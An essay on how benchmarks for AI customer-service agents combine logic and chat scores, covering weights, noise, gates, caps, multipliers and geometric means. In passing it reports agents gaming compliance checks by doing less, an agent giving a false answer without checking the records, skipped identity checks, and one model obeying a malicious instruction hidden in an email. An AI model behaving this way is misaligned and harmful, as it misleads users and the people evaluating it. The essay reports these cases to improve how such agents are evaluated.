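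First place depends much less on the weights. Claude Opus 4.5 (72.10 on logic, 74.68 on chat) has the highest logic score of any model, and of the three in the table, only Sonnet beats it on chat. Opus ranks first when the logic weight is above 0.574, and Sonnet does when it is below. No other model can rank first, whatever the weights.

The more scores a ranking combines, the more the choice of weights can change it. In *Rank-optimal weighting*, Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016) looked for the weights that would rank each of 36 countries highest in the OECD's Better Life Index, which has 11 dimensions and lets users set their own weights. For 19 of them, they found a set of weights that put the country first, often with many of the weights set to zero.

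Of the 351 pairs of models in SAGE, 262 keep their order at every weight because one model leads on both axes. The other 89 each have a break-even weight, and 24 of these weights lie between 0.7 and 0.9. An evaluator who considers any weight in that range reasonable can rely on the other 327 orderings, or 93 per cent of the total.

### Step 2: work out the effective weights

With a nominal weight of 0.8, logic can still produce more or less than 80 per cent of the differences between models. If every model had a logic score of 70, logic would add 56 points to every composite and have no effect on the ranking. Something similar happened in *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), which had seven recent models run a simulated online clothes shop. A tenth of the composite depended on whether the model kept attending to the shop. All seven got full marks, so that part had an effective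 weight of zero.

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) compared indicators' nominal weights with their real influence in six published indices and found a close match in only one. In a British university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20 per cent but about 9 per cent of the influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11 to 33 per cent, yet all four indicators had nearly the same influence because they were strongly correlated.

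They explain the effect of unequal spread with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is seven for publications and one for each of the others, and the three are unrelated, publications account for 78 per cent of the variation in the total. Teaching and administration account for 11 per cent each. (The paper prints 1.6 per cent for these two, but its own formula gives 11, and the three shares must add up to 100.)

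SAGE's better models are in a similar position. Among the 19 with logic scores above 65, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points for logic and 6.2 for chat. Multiplying these by the weights gives spreads of about 1.7 and 1.2 points, a split of 58 to 42 instead of the 80 to 20 set by the weights.

The two axes are also correlated, so part of the variation in the composite belongs to both. A standard formula for effective weights divides that part equally. With $\sigma_L$, $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_S$ for the standard deviations of logic, chat and the composite, and $r$ for the correlation between the axes, the effective weight of logic is

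$$e_L = \frac{(w_L \sigma_L)^2 + r\,(w_L \sigma_L)(w_C \sigma_C)}{\sigma_S^2}$$

For the 19 models, this gives 61 per cent for logic and 39 per cent for chat. Other groups of models from the same table give very different percentages.

| Models | Spread of logic | Spread of chat | Correlation | Effective weights, logic to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 0.78 | 81 to 19 |
| 19 with logic above 65 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 0.45 | 61 to 39 |
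| 9 with chat above 65 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 85 to 15 |
| Top four by composite | 0.8 | 3.4 | −0.69 | 42 to 58 |

A cut-off on logic narrows the spread of logic scores, which lowers their effective weight, and a cut-off on chat does the same to chat scores. SAGE's effective weight of 61 per cent for logic therefore applies only to the group of models it was calculated from. The most useful effective weight is one calculated from the models the reader is choosing between. For a company choosing among the top four, chat produces more than half of the differences in the combined score, although four models are too few for an exact figure.

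An evaluator could raise the nominal weight of logic until its effective weight reached 80 per cent. For the 19 models, that takes a nominal weight of about 0.89, or eight chat points for each logic point. If the original rate of four to one came from the cost of errors, raising it would be a mistake, because a wrongly charged penalty costs the same however much the models differ. The target can also be impossible to reach without negative weights, as Paruolo and colleagues found for four of the five indices where they tried to match influence to the stated weights. It is better to keep the exchange rate and publish the effective weights beside it.

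Correlation between indicators also explains why the weights sometimes hardly matter. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) separates the influence an indicator shares with the others from the influence it has on its own. If nearly all of an indicator's influence is shared, changing its weight may have very little effect.

A simple version of their method, which assumes linear relationships, can be applied to SAGE. Across all 27 models, the chat score alone accounts for 74 per cent of the variation in the composite. The part of the chat score that the logic score doesn't predict accounts for 2 per cent. Among the 19 better models, the figures are 63 and 19 per cent, so the chat weight has much more effect on their order.

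### Step 3: try other scales

Adding the same number to every chat score changes no ranking. Multiplying every chat score by a factor $a$ does, because it also multiplies the gaps:

$$w^* = \frac{a\,\Delta C}{a\,\Delta C + \Delta L}$$

This matters for rubrics that cannot reach 0 or 100. SAGE's may be one, depending on how Shi and colleagues converted the judges' marks, which they do not explain. If they divided the marks by 9, stretching the scale to run from 0 to 100 would multiply the gaps by 1.5, and the three models would swap places only at a weight of about 0.88.

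If Shi and colleagues had already stretched the scale, dividing by 9 instead would shrink the gaps by a third. The break-even weight would fall to about 0.76, and DeepSeek would rank above Gemini and Sonnet at SAGE's own weights. Language model judges can also shrink the gaps, because their scores are often skewed and bunched towards the middle of the scale, according to *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026).

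Another common choice is the z-score, the standardized scale that PARADISE uses. This gives both axes the same spread, but it makes the exchange rate depend on which models are in the table. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on z-scores, the number of raw chat points that make up for one raw logic point is

$$4 \times \frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_L}$$

| Scores | Chat points per logic point | Equivalent logic weight on raw scores | Order of the three |
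|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 4.0 | 0.80 | Sonnet, Gemini, DeepSeek |
| z-scores over all 27 models | 4.3 | 0.81 | Sonnet, Gemini, DeepSeek |
| z-scores without Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 0.84 | DeepSeek, Gemini, Sonnet |
| z-scores over the 19 with logic above 65 | 11.4 | 0.92 | DeepSeek, Gemini, Sonnet |

Removing the last-place model reverses the order of the models in second, third and fourth place, although none of the three has changed. Paruolo and colleagues also note that z-scores make it harder to compare editions of an index and may not work well when a few values are extreme, as Llama-3.1-8B's are. A fixed scale with defined end points is safer for a benchmark that will add new models.

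How the evaluator treats failed runs can matter more than the scale or the weights. *CogArena* (2026), which tests agents on behavioural experiments, finds the same ranking under four sets of weights when it averages over all sessions. When it counts only sessions in which it could measure the behaviour, one Qwen model's score rises from 26.4 to 48.3.

SAGE may have a similar problem with Gemini 3 Flash, which ranks eighth with a composite of 68.28 and returned unreadable output in 8.92 per cent of cases. If SAGE scored those outputs as zero, the model's average on its readable outputs would be about 75. Opus would average about 73 on the same basis, so Gemini 3 Flash would rank first if only readable outputs counted. Changing the weights could not move it above Opus, because Opus scores higher on both axes.

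### Step 4: compare the gaps with the noise

With SAGE's weights, Sonnet leads Gemini 3 Pro by 0.16 points, and Gemini leads DeepSeek by 0.11. Shi and colleagues do not report confidence intervals, standard errors or the number of conversations, so readers cannot tell directly whether gaps this small would appear again in a second run.

A rough estimate is still possible. The lowest non-zero rate of unreadable output in the table is 0.02 per cent, which implies at least about 4,000 outputs for that model. Suppose each model had 5,000 scored turns, and the composite for a single turn had a standard deviation of 20 points. If the turns were independent, the standard error of the difference between two models would be

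$$20 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{5000}} = 0.4$$

A gap usually needs to be about twice its standard error to be good evidence of a real difference, which makes the threshold here 0.8 points. Opus's lead of 1.06 over Sonnet is above that threshold, and the gaps between the next three models are far below it. The true noise could be smaller if the models faced the same customers, or larger because turns from the same conversation resemble each other.

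Break-even weights are uncertain for the same reason. If the logic gap between Sonnet and Gemini were half a point larger or smaller than the published 1.17, their break-even weight would be 0.77 or 0.89 instead of 0.824. Three decimal places are useful for checking the arithmetic but don't show how uncertain the weight is.

A bootstrap is the best way to measure sampling noise. The evaluator draws test cases at random, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculates the ranking. After a few thousand repetitions, the share of samples in which system A beats system B shows how secure their order is. Each draw should keep both systems' results on a case together, and should include all the turns of a conversation.

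Cases written from the same template should also be grouped. *Dual Exam* (2026), a test of agents that work with both images and text, has 200 social cases built from only 40 templates, and it warns against treating them as 200 independent observations. It also points out that trying other weights does not replace measuring uncertainty. Applying new weights to the same scores cannot show what scores a new set of conversations would have produced.

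Judges also add noise. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), in which coding agents build computer games from written designs, used a language model to score the same rules in the same code repeatedly. Two judgements of the same rule differed by at least a quarter of the scale in 13 per cent of cases for small games and 9 per cent for big ones. When *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) switched to a different judge, the rank correlations with its two original rankings were only 0.67 and 0.50.

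In StoreBench, both the weights and noise can affect whether human experts rank above the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The humans scored 0.708 on average and DeepSeek 0.700. The humans scored higher on reliability (0.944 to 0.852) but slightly lower on business (0.599 to 0.614). Business has a weight of 0.7 and reliability 0.2. Moving weight from reliability to business would put DeepSeek ahead once the business weight reached about 0.77.

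The choice of which human attempts to count matters even more. Raghuvanshi and colleagues kept one attempt for each of 33 test cases. In three cases, the attempt they kept replaced an earlier one, and two of those replacements came after coaching. Counting the earliest completed attempts instead lowers the human average to 0.656, below both DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.8. A table of alternative weights is therefore not enough to support the claim that human experts beat every model.

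### Step 5: publish the range for each ordering

A benchmark can report all this in a short table beside the ranking. For SAGE, it might look like this:

| Ordering at SAGE's weights | Logic weights for which it holds | Gap at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 above Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Above 0.57 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 above DeepSeek-V3.2 | All | 1.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro | Below 0.82 | 0.16 |
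| Gemini 3 Pro above DeepSeek-V3.2 | Below 0.82 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 above Kimi-K2.5 | All | 2.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 above MiniMax-M2.1 | Above 0.80 | 0.06 |

The same four models rank highest at every logic weight above 0.57. Opus is probably first, with Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 close behind in no settled order. MiniMax-M2.1's rank depends as much on the weights as on the model itself, falling from fifth at a logic weight of 0.7 to seventh at 0.8 and tenth at 0.9.

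A similar check works with three or more axes, although there is no single break-even weight. The difference between two systems' composite scores is linear in the weights, so it is largest and smallest when one axis has all the weight. A system that outscores another on every axis therefore ranks above it under any weights. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* uses this to show that 30 of the 36 pairwise orderings of its nine agents hold under any weights, and that the top three places never change. If each of its three axes gets at least a sixth of the weight, 34 of the orderings hold.

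Many papers instead summarise the effect of new weights in a rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order. The results vary a great deal:

- *FinTrace* (2026) tests agents on financial tasks with three program-based measures and six from LLM judges. Giving the two groups equal weight left a rank correlation of 0.974 with the published ranking.
- *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) compared weights learned from human preferences with equal weights, and the correlations were 0.93 and 0.89 for its two types of prompt.
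- *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), on language models that answer surveys in place of people, found a correlation of only 0.50 after putting all the weight on two of its five components.

Two rankings can be highly correlated and still differ in the one place a reader cares about. Raising SAGE's logic weight from 0.80 to 0.83 swaps only eight of the 351 pairs of models, and the Kendall rank correlation, which is based on counting pairs, is 0.95. But three of those swaps reverse the order of Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek, so a company that buys the second-best model would buy a different one.

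The weights matter least when one system leads on every axis by more than the noise. In StoreBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads the other models on business and reliability and ties on attendance, so it is the top model under any weights. The size of each lead still needs checking. In SAGE, Opus beats DeepSeek-V3.2 on both axes, but by only 0.02 points on logic. If DeepSeek-V3.2's true logic score were half a point higher, it would rank above Opus at logic weights above about 0.93.

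## Alternatives to a weighted sum

A weighted sum lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on the other. Other rules make this harder or impossible. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) sorts aggregation rules into three classes. Under a fully compensatory rule, such as the weighted sum, a fixed gain on one axis always offsets a one-point loss on the other. Under a partially compensatory rule, the gain needed to offset each further loss grows as the weak score falls. Under a non-compensatory rule, the lower score caps the overall score, however high the other score is.

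### Four invented agents under nine rules

The first agent in the table below scores 90 on both logical compliance and chat quality. The second follows the procedure perfectly but writes badly. The third writes perfectly but has a logic score of only 60. The fourth follows the procedure perfectly, but its messages are almost worthless.

All the averages use weights of 0.8 for logic and 0.2 for chat. Rules with minimums set them at 80 for logic and 30 for chat. For the multiplier, the example assumes that the violation rate equals the logic score's shortfall below 100, so a logic score of 90 means a rate of 10 per cent.

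| Rule | Logic 90, chat 90 | Logic 100, chat 40 | Logic 60, chat 100 | Logic 100, chat 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 90 | 88 | 68 | 81 |
| Gate: 0 if either score misses its minimum | 90 | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap: at most 30 if either score misses its minimum | 90 | 88 | 30 | 30 |
| Weighted sum, but never above the logic score | 90 | 88 | 60 | 81 |
| Weighted sum, but never above the lower score | 90 | 40 | 60 | 5 |
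| Weighted sum times (1 − violation rate)² | 73 | 88 | 24 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 90 | 83 | 66 | 55 |
| Pass on both axes | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| No composite: keep every agent that no other beats | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |

The weighted sum gives the fourth agent a score of 81, although customers could hardly use its messages. The alternatives give that agent scores ranging from 0 to 81 because they protect against different failures.

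### Gates and caps

A gate rejects any system that misses a minimum, and a weighted sum then ranks the rest. Gong and colleagues score their investment advisers this way. With $K = 1$ for an adviser that complies with the rules throughout the test and $K = 0$ for any other, the total is

$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } K = 0 \\ w_I S_I + w_B S_B + w_C S_{\text{content}} & \text{if } K = 1 \end{cases}$$

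The gate gives a score of zero to any adviser with a breach, so an adviser that promises guaranteed returns cannot win by making its clients money. The drawback is that the score doesn't distinguish one breach from a hundred. How well the gate works in practice is still unknown, because all eight advisers passed it, so it never changed a ranking.

A compliance gate also needs a check that the agent did something, since an agent that does nothing breaks few rules. *Anchor* (2026), which covers automatic checks of agents' work, sets the whole reward to zero if the agent leaves every relevant record untouched in one kind of task, or leaves a broken plan unrepaired in another. Without these gates, both kinds of task would reward inactivity. A customer service agent could similarly avoid breaking rules by transferring everybody to a human.

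A cap on the total score is a softer form of gate. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) computes a weighted sum of ten scores, then limits the total to 30 if the score for security, faithfulness to tool outputs or execution integrity is 29.9 or lower. Security has a weight of only 0.08, so without the cap, an agent that scored zero on security and perfectly on everything else would get 92.

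The cap can turn a small difference in the security score into a large difference in the total. If all other scores are perfect, a security score of 30 gives a total of 94.4, but a security score of 29.9 gives a total of 30, so a drop of a tenth of a point in one judge's score lowers the total by about 64 points.

Averaging scores across tasks can also hide the cap's effect. Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks, and GPT-5 hit the cap on two of them. Its other seven scores average 95, which brings its overall mean to 80.6. That looks like the score of a good agent with some room for improvement. Readers who want to know about critical failures also need the number of capped tasks.

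A cap also depends on the scores that trigger it. In a task with a malicious instruction hidden in an email, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91, and none of the three critical scores was low enough to trigger the cap. However, another part of the same framework classed the run as "Unsafe_Compliance", meaning that the agent understood the instruction and carried it out. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every run, including its own, and each model attempted each task only once.

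### A critical score as a ceiling

Sharma and colleagues avoid the cliff in AgentPex, their tool for checking agents against the rules in their instructions. Seven evaluators each give a score $S_i$ from 0 to 100, with weights $w_i$ of 3 for critical evaluators, 2 for important ones and 1 for the rest. The total is the weighted average or the lowest critical score, whichever is smaller:

$$S = \min\left(\min_{c \,\in\, \text{critical}} S_c,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

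If the lowest critical score drops by one point, the total drops by at most about one point, so small differences between judges affect the total less than they do with a cap.

With only two axes, the weights have no effect if both scores are critical, because a weighted average is never below the lower of the two. If only logic is critical, good writing can no longer raise an agent above its logic score, but the fourth agent in the table still scores 81. In SAGE, making only logic critical would move Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second place to fourth, because its composite would fall to its logic score of 70.10.

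AgentPex's list of critical evaluators has an odd effect: small lapses of style can lower the ceiling on the total score, while a skipped identity check may lower only the average. One critical evaluator checks the rules on the agent's output, which include rules on tone. In the airline run where the agent commented on a customer's itinerary, that evaluator gave 85 for four small lapses of style, and 85 became the total. The evaluator that checks the order of steps, such as verifying the customer's identity before changing an account, is only "important". The model that skipped identity checks, o4-mini, had the highest average total of the three models tested, at 62.9.

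Taking a minimum also turns random error into a downward bias. If an agent deserves 70 from each of two critical evaluators, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lower of the two scores averages about 67. Each additional critical evaluator would lower that average further.

### Multipliers

A multiplier reduces the total in proportion to the agent's violations. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, tests whether agents that answer questions about a company's records use evidence they are entitled to use. If $v$ is the share of tool calls that break a rule on access or dates, the final score is

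$$S_{\text{adj}} = (w_a S_{\text{answer}} + w_t S_{\text{trajectory}}) \times (1 - v)^2$$

The trajectory score measures whether the agent looked in the right places. The score is multiplied by the square of one minus the violation rate, so a violation rate of 25 per cent leaves 56 per cent of the score, a rate of 50 per cent leaves 25, and a rate of 75 per cent leaves 6. The first violations reduce the score the most, by about two per cent for each percentage point.

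In Flynt's best-known example, an agent was asked whether a certain page existed on the company's internal wiki. The agent said that it did not, but the page did exist, and the agent had never opened it. Two LLM judges, which saw only the question and the reply, scored the reply 0.90 and 0.85. GroundEval compared the reply with the records and scored it 0.

The agent's combined score was 0.191, although the paper's abstract presents this zero as the overall score. The agent earned 0.273 for its search, which has a weight of 0.7. The multiplier made no difference, because the agent had broken no access rule. The example is a good reason to check an agent's reply against the log and the records, but it is not evidence for using a multiplier. A second example isn't evidence for it either. The agent opened off-limits documents seven times, but its published score of 0.230 is exactly what the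 formula gives with no penalty.

A multiplier based on the violation rate is better suited to frequent small violations than to rare serious ones, and this weakness matters for customer service. An agent that makes one forbidden payment in 100 tool calls keeps 98 per cent of its score, and it can keep more by making extra harmless calls.

The multiplier also guards against weak performance only on the axis that supplies the violation rate. In the table of invented agents, it ranks the balanced agent third, behind the agent with worthless messages, because the balanced agent's logic score of 90 lowers its total by almost a fifth. Part of that reduction is double counting, since violations lower both the logic score and the multiplier.

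Other evaluations use the same idea without the square. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) uses an agent's average adherence to limits on tools, resources and information flow as a multiplier, so an agent scores high only if it completes the task and respects the limits.

### The geometric mean

A weighted geometric mean multiplies the two scores instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents:

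$$S = L^{0.8} \times C^{0.2}$$

A score of zero on either axis makes the whole composite zero. That sounds strict, but with these weights the result stays close to the weighted sum until the chat score is very low. For an agent with a logic score of 100, the two rules give:

| Chat score | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 96 | 92 | 88 | 84 | 81 | 80 |
| Geometric mean | 96 | 90 | 83 | 72 | 55 | 0 |

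The geometric mean still gives 83 to an agent with perfect logic and a chat score of 40, so it does little for anyone who finds that agent's messages unacceptable. The correction would be even smaller in SAGE if Shi and colleagues divide the judges' marks by 9, because the lowest possible chat score would then be 33 and a model with perfect logic could never score below 80.

DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.1 have different profiles, but their weighted sums are only 0.06 points apart. Using a geometric mean instead gives them 68.31 and 68.25, which leaves the gap unchanged.

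What does change is the exchange rate. The number of chat points that make up for one lost logic point is

$$4 \times \frac{C}{L}$$

The rate is 4 for an agent with equal scores, as in the weighted sum. For an agent with 100 on logic and 40 on chat, it is 1.6, because each chat point raises the overall score more when the chat score is low. For an agent with 60 on logic and 100 on chat, it is 6.7. A company may well prefer this varying rate to a constant one, but a varying rate still allows trade-offs that the company might refuse. *PRISM* (2025) takes the geometric mean of three ratios, each comparing a system with a deployment requirement, and treats a result of 1 as meeting the requirements overall. With equal weights, a system that reaches half of one requirement, double another and exactly meets the third still gets 1.

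In *Add or Multiply?*, Tofallis recommends multiplication for another reason. Unlike a weighted sum, a product does not need the scores to be on a common scale. Doubling every chat score, for example, raises every geometric mean by the same percentage and does not change the ranking. Moving the zero point, however, can change the ranking. Stretching SAGE's marks so that 3 becomes 0 moves the zero point, so the unexplained conversion could affect a geometric mean as well.

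Zeros need special treatment when scores are multiplied. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) rescales each measure so that the worst organisation gets exactly zero, then replaces the zeros with a billionth before multiplying. The choice of floor can decide the result. For an agent with 100 on logic and 0 on chat, a floor of one billionth on a scale from 0 to 1 gives a composite of 1.6, while a floor of 0.05 gives 55.

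The same paper suggests that evaluators who don't want to choose between the two means calculate both and look for large differences. A gap like the fourth agent's, 81 against 55, shows that a high average depends on one strong score making up for a very weak one.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats the arithmetic and geometric means as two members of one family. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the family is

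$$M_p = \left(0.8\,L^p + 0.2\,C^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the weighted sum, and letting $p$ approach 0 gives the geometric mean. Lower values of $p$ penalize a low score more heavily. At $p = -1$, which gives the harmonic mean, the agent with 100 and 40 gets 77 and the agent with 100 and 5 gets 21. As $p$ falls without limit, the result approaches the lower of the two scores. The paper recommends keeping $p$ between −1 and 1, because a pure minimum rises only when the lower score improves.

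The United Nations' Human Development Index, a prominent precedent, uses a geometric mean instead of a sum, so a country cannot make up for a very low result on one dimension as easily.

### Multiplying by the part that matters most

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *VAHBench*, combine a geometric mean with a stricter rule for one component. Their agents produce short drama series from a written brief. The total is

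$$S = 100 \times \text{Completeness} \times \text{Quality}^{3/4} \times \text{Process}^{1/4}$$

Quality is a geometric mean of three dimensions. Process covers whether production tasks succeeded and whether the agent reported them honestly. Completeness has an exponent of 1, so an agent that delivers a tenth of the series can get at most 10 points. If the rest of the formula comes to 0.8, the agent gets 8 points. It would get 45 with a simple average of 0.1 and 0.8, and 28 with a geometric mean.

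Averaged over four language models, the coding agent Codex had higher quality than Claude Code (0.62 against 0.51) but much lower completeness (0.14 against 0.81). Codex's total was 8.5 and Claude Code's was 47.9, which is the right ranking for a customer who ordered a whole series.

The drawback is that completeness almost determines the ranking. Across 180 runs, its rank correlation with the total was 0.96. Zhang and colleagues therefore publish the components as well. When they compared systems on the same brief with the same language model, the more complete series had the lower quality in 55.7 per cent of pairs, excluding ties.

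In SAGE, the action is the natural choice for such a factor. If every turn with the wrong action scored zero, no scenario's average could exceed the share of turns with the right action. The composite for e-commerce refunds would then be at most 29.5 instead of 66.9. This would be harsh on agents that fail only at the last step, but a wrong refund would no longer lose fewer points than a worthless message.

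### A pass on both axes

A joint pass rate is the share of conversations that meet a minimum on both axes. For example, CXBench counts runs with both the right outcome and the right process, and EVA-Bench applies several minimums within each axis.

A minimum chat score has to apply to each conversation separately. If it applied only to the average, an agent that averaged 40 would pass a minimum of 30 even if it scored 0 in half of its conversations.

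Counting only the runs that pass on both measures also helps reveal agents that comply by avoiding work. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks that can block an agent's tool calls. In airline cases, the agent made only a third as many changes to the database with the checks on, so a lower violation rate could just mean that it did less. *NOMOS* therefore reports "safe completion", the share of runs that pass the benchmark's own test and contain no violation. In retail cases, the agent made as many changes with the checks as without them, and safe completion did not fall.

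### Two scores and no composite

The last option is to publish both scores and let readers combine them. Readers can still shorten the list by dropping any agent if another scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. Of the invented agents, only the fourth drops out, because the second has the same logic score and a higher chat score.

Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 remain of SAGE's 27 models, and the choice between them depends on whether one logic point is worth more than 1.35 chat points. A company can probably answer that without settling on exact weights, so this is a better way to choose a model from the table than debating weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

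The method does not remove unacceptable systems, however, so a buyer has to set minimum scores first. Among EVA-Bench's 12 voice systems, four remain, and two of them fail the experience test in more than 97 per cent of calls. Those two remain because no other system beats their accuracy without doing worse on experience or some other part of accuracy.

Separate scores can also capture differences that neither logical compliance nor chat quality measures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes two hypothetical file-management agents that both succeed at 80 per cent of their tasks, but one fails harmlessly and the other occasionally destroys data. Because accuracy alone would rate them equally, the paper measures the severity of failures separately, and it scores compliance even when breaking a rule did no harm.

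### Objections to minimums

Gates, caps and joint passes all need a threshold, which is as much a value judgement as a weight and may matter more. *AgentStripes* (2026) assigns maturity levels to 30 software repositories for AI agents. The safety gate alone limits the level of 20 of them, and lowering the minimum safety rating from 2 to 1 would change the final level of 13. The authors chose the thresholds by judgement.

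Choosing the minimum score takes judgement, but people who know the work can base that judgement on real cases. An evaluator can show them conversations with a wide range of scores, without revealing the scores, and ask which ones they would have allowed. The evaluator then sets the minimum at the score where a clear majority starts to approve the conversations. Publishing the verdicts for a slightly higher and a slightly lower minimum shows how much the verdicts depend on that choice.

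Noise is a bigger problem for a threshold than for an average. Suppose an agent's true logic score is 81, the minimum passing score is 80, and the measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The agent will wrongly fail about 31 per cent of the time, and an agent with a true score of 79 will wrongly pass at the same rate.

Lonkar therefore wants a gate to use an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the measured rate. Even an agent with no observed errors has a bound above zero. For $n$ independent cases without an error and a confidence level of $1 - \alpha$, the bound is

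$$U = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

At 95 per cent confidence, 120 faultless cases show only that the error rate is below about 2.5 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes 299 faultless cases, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. Real tests need more because turns from the same conversation are not independent. Tests with several gates also need more, because each gate gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. If two gates share the 5 per cent risk equally, showing an error rate below 0.1 per cent takes 3,688 faultless cases per gate.

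This approach rejects some good agents by design, for lack of evidence. That seems right for identity checks or large payments, but applying the same standard to every small rule would require more testing than a company could finish.

A judge's mistakes are harder to deal with, because more data will not remove them. Gong and colleagues' compliance judge had an agreement of 0.80 with the experts' final ratings, compared with 0.98 among the experts themselves. Under a gate that allows no breach, the chance of wrongly scoring an adviser zero grows with the number of messages. If a judge wrongly flags one message in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an adviser that sends 500 faultless messages has a 39 per cent chance of scoring zero.

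Even a rule written as code can reject permitted actions. *NOMOS* replayed successful runs to see which tool calls its checks would have refused, then showed 109 refusals to a strong LLM judge. The judge considered 57 of the refused calls permissible, but it was sometimes wrong. The transcripts supported six of the disputed refusals, which concerned the authentication of retail customers. They contradicted three others, which had blocked an upgrade that the airline's policy allows.

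A human should therefore review verdicts that would reject a system, at least when the judge is unsure. Lonkar derives a rule for when review is worthwhile in document processing, and the same arithmetic works for a verdict. Let $q$ be the chance that the automatic verdict is right, $r$ the chance that a reviewer still gets it wrong, $c$ the cost of the review and $M$ the cost of a wrong verdict. Review pays if

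$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{M}$$

If a wrong verdict costs 1,000 euros, a review costs 50 euros and reviewers are wrong 3 per cent of the time, a review saves money on average when the verdict has less than a 92 per cent chance of being right.

Strict rules can also leave too few passes to compare versions of an agent. In *CXBench*, only three of GPT-4o-mini's 120 runs passed on both outcome and process. If a new version passed in five, it would be unclear whether the agent had improved or the difference was chance. Publishing the underlying scores beside the verdicts mostly solves this, because the scores can show whether the agent is improving while the verdict determines whether it may be used.

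### Which rule suits which job

| Job | Suitable rule | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a defect | No composite | Both scores, their parts, and the transcripts of failures |
| Ranking | Minimums first, then a weighted sum | Both scores, break-even weights and the systems that missed a minimum |
| Deciding on a release | A pass on each axis, with separate limits for serious errors | Error counts, confidence bounds and the number of test cases |
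| Training | A product or a soft multiplier, with a check for inactivity | Each score over the course of training |

A weighted sum is still a sensible way to rank the remaining systems once all of them are acceptable. A geometric mean is a reasonable alternative if the company wants agents with balanced scores, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 it is a poor substitute for a minimum chat score.

Release decisions need limits on specific errors as well as on the two scores. A company might accept an average logic score of 90 but no more than one wrong payment in 1,000 conversations. Lonkar adds that the company must set its limits before it sees the results and must not relax them when no system qualifies. The company can instead keep a human in charge of cases the agent cannot yet handle safely.

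A hard gate is least suited to training. If every attempt at a task breaks a rule, every attempt scores zero, and a method that learns by comparing attempts has no difference in scores to learn from. Stoianov and colleagues used a softer multiplier for their bank's support agent. A judge scores each answer against a rulebook, and the multiplier lowers the reward for violations but always leaves at least 40 per cent of it. If two answers break the same rule, the more accurate one therefore still earns more.

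A check on facts alone would miss some violations, because a true statement can still break a rule. For example, the agent can look up the bonus that a customer gets for inviting a friend, but it isn't allowed to tell the friend the amount. Adding the multiplier reduced the rate of unsupported statements, but the agent also scored lower on matching the conversation's intent.

A developer who trains an agent on a compliance judge's scores should use a different judge, or human reviewers, for the release decision. Otherwise the agent may pass because it has learned what the first judge overlooks.
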